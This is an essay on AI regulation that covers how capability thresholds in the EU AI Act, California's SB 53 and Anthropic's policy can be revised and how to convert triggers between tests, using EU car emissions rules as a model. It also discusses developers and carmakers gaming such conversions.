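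None of this is law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a Democratic member was still pressing for a committee to take up the act in September and add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. In late October, Newsquawk relayed a report that senators from both parties had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. The company reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current session.

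### Legal powers to revise a threshold

A threshold that is well chosen today will soon need revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the request of the state's governor, recommends that lawmakers provide ways to update a threshold's value and to replace its metric. Replacing the metric matters because changing the value can't fix every fault. Lowering a compute threshold, for example, catches smaller models, but it doesn't make the number of training operations a better sign of what those models can do.

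| Rule | Who can change the threshold | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | By a delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature | By a new law, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Anthropic's leaked draft bill | Congress | By a new law |
| Anthropic's own policy | Its board | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, and the board consults the trust |

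The EU comes closest to the Californian advice. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when technical progress requires it, and lets it add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules it writes under powers granted by an existing law. Parliament and the Council of member states have three months to object, which they can extend by three more. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 2.4 in those six months. Even this procedure therefore lags behind technical progress, though by far less than a new law would.

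The EU's Code of Practice adds detail that officials can revise without amending the AI Act. But the Code is voluntary, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts. So a court could reject the Commission's reading of a threshold.

Anthropic's draft would be the hardest to revise. Hashim notes that it does not authorize the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that it would override the state laws that might otherwise supply those standards.

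The draft Great American AI Act handles revision by having its transparency and audit sections expire after three years. It defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 4.6 × 10^23 when the sections expired. The expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit the rules, but the duties disappear if they can't agree. It would be safer to require a regulator to review the threshold by a set date, with the old threshold staying in force until a new one replaces it.

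### How the EU converted its car emissions limits

Regulators also have to revise thresholds when a better test replaces the old one. The EU's carbon dioxide limit for new cars, an average of 95 grams per kilometre, was based on a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). From September 2017 the EU phased in a stricter test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The same car usually emits more on the new test because it is longer, faster and closer to real driving. Applying the 95-gram limit to the new results would have tightened it by accident.

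The Commission kept the old limit in force and converted results from the new test into equivalents for the old one. Under its Implementing Regulation 2017/1153, carmakers tested their cars on the new procedure, and a computer model then estimated what each car would have emitted on the old one. The authorities accepted a carmaker's own figure for the old test if the estimate exceeded it by no more than 4%. Otherwise the car generally had to take the old test in a laboratory.

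From 2021 the limits themselves moved to the new test. Regulation (EU) 2019/631 gave each manufacturer a converted target:

new target = average on the new test in 2020 × (2020 target on the old test / average on the old test in 2020)

If a manufacturer had a target of 95 and its cars averaged 100 on the old test and 120 on the new one, its new target would be 120 × 95/100, or 114. It would have to cut emissions by 5% on either scale, so the conversion leaves the limit as strict as before.

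The formula also gives manufacturers a reason to overstate emissions on the new test. If the manufacturer reported 127 instead of 120, its target would rise to about 121, and it could comply the next year without improving its cars. In 2018 the Commission noticed that carmakers were declaring higher values on the new test than they had measured. The regulation therefore based the starting point for the 2025 and 2030 targets on measured rather than declared emissions.

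### Converting a trigger to a new AI test

The same steps would work for a capability threshold:

1. Run the old and new tests on the same models, with the same tools and budget, before the old test becomes too easy.
2. Find the score on the new test that corresponds to the old trigger, by a method chosen in advance.
3. Publish the method, the scores and the margin of error, and have outsiders check them.
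4. Keep the old trigger and its duties in force until the new trigger replaces them.

Suppose a rule takes effect at 60% on an old hacking test, and an evaluator runs six models on both versions.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 22% |
| B | 50% | 30% |
| C | 58% | 37% |
| D | 66% | 45% |
| E | 75% | 55% |
| F | 85% | 68% |

If a regulator kept the 60% trigger on the new test, it would exempt model E, which is well above the trigger on the old test. Interpolating between models C and D gives a new trigger of 39%. A straight line fitted to all six models gives about 40.5%, and the ratio of the two averages, as in the car formula, gives about 41%. The rule would apply to a new model that scores 40% under the first method but not under the other two. None of the methods is clearly wrong, so the regulator has to choose one before anyone knows the new model's score.

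Six models are also far fewer than Costa's estimate calls for. The regulator should set the new trigger somewhat below the best estimate until it has enough results.

A developer could manipulate this conversion, as carmakers might have manipulated theirs. If it gets the highest possible scores from the six older models on the new test, the new score equivalent to 60% on the old test rises. The developer can then test its next model less thoroughly and stay below the trigger. An outside evaluator should therefore run the comparison, and later models should be tested at least as thoroughly as the older ones.

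AI regulators can't rely on simulation as the Commission can. Engineers can simulate a car's fuel use from its weight, engine and gearbox, but nobody has a comparable simulation that converts a model's score on one test into its score on another, so evaluators have to run both tests.

Conversion also preserves any mistake in the original limit. If 60% on the old test was too high, the equivalent 39% on the new one is too high. A regulator that wants a stricter rule should convert first and tighten afterwards, as a separate decision with its own reasons. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of the change came from the new test rather than a new view of the danger.

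### Honest corrections and moved lines

A company that changes a threshold may be fixing a fault or avoiding an unwelcome result, and the new text can look the same in both cases. Three changes to Anthropic's policy show how hard it is to tell which reason applies.

In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months in the next version of its policy. Anthropic said that the delay had let its teams elicit the models' abilities better and that the short interval led to rushed work. This explanation is plausible because weak elicitation was a real problem, but the company still relaxed a rule it had just broken.

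On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models at its biological weapons threshold, so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger at this threshold came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that a few employees stealing the model would not change this much. Eight days later, the company activated the standard for Claude Opus 4. The argument concerns the threat, so it would have been equally good a year earlier, but Anthropic made it just as the requirement was about to apply.

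On 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for its next risk report, Anthropic revised the AI research threshold so that AI's contribution would not count if the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing. The change probably made little difference to the report's conclusion, since the pace was rising. It also fits the threshold's stated purpose of catching runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits has been difficult to define.

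None of these cases proves bad faith. Outsiders know the timing only because Anthropic publishes dated versions and a change log. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, which reveals the change but doesn't guarantee anyone time to object beforehand.

A useful test is whether the reason for a change would have been just as good if the model had scored differently. "Ten of the tasks reject correct solutions" passes this test. "The model is above the line but seems harmless" does not, although it may be a good reason to examine whether the line is in the right place. Several safeguards would make the test easier to apply:

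- **A setup fixed beforehand.** Before testing, the developer gives an outside party the version of the test, the metric, the elicitation budget and the rule for handling faulty tasks.
- **Dated versions.** Every version of the threshold stays public, with the changes marked.
- **Reasons for each change.** The developer explains what was wrong, who proposed and approved the change, and which past results would have come out differently.
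- **A default during disputes.** The safeguards apply from the moment a model meets the trigger until someone other than the developer decides that they are unnecessary.

Some faults in a test are discovered only because of a surprising result, as when OpenAI audited the coding tasks that its models kept failing. Forbidding all corrections after results are known would therefore keep bad tests in use. A better rule would apply a stricter threshold at once and a looser one only to the next model, unless an outside evaluator agrees that the current result was wrong.

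The default, whether safeguards are on or off during a dispute, matters because disputes take time, and a wrong default does more harm the longer it lasts. It also affects how long the dispute takes. If the safeguards are off, the developer, which holds most of the evidence, gains from delay. If they are on, it has a reason to produce that evidence quickly. The regulator might then be the one to delay, so the rule should set a deadline for its decision and let the developer go to court if the regulator misses it.
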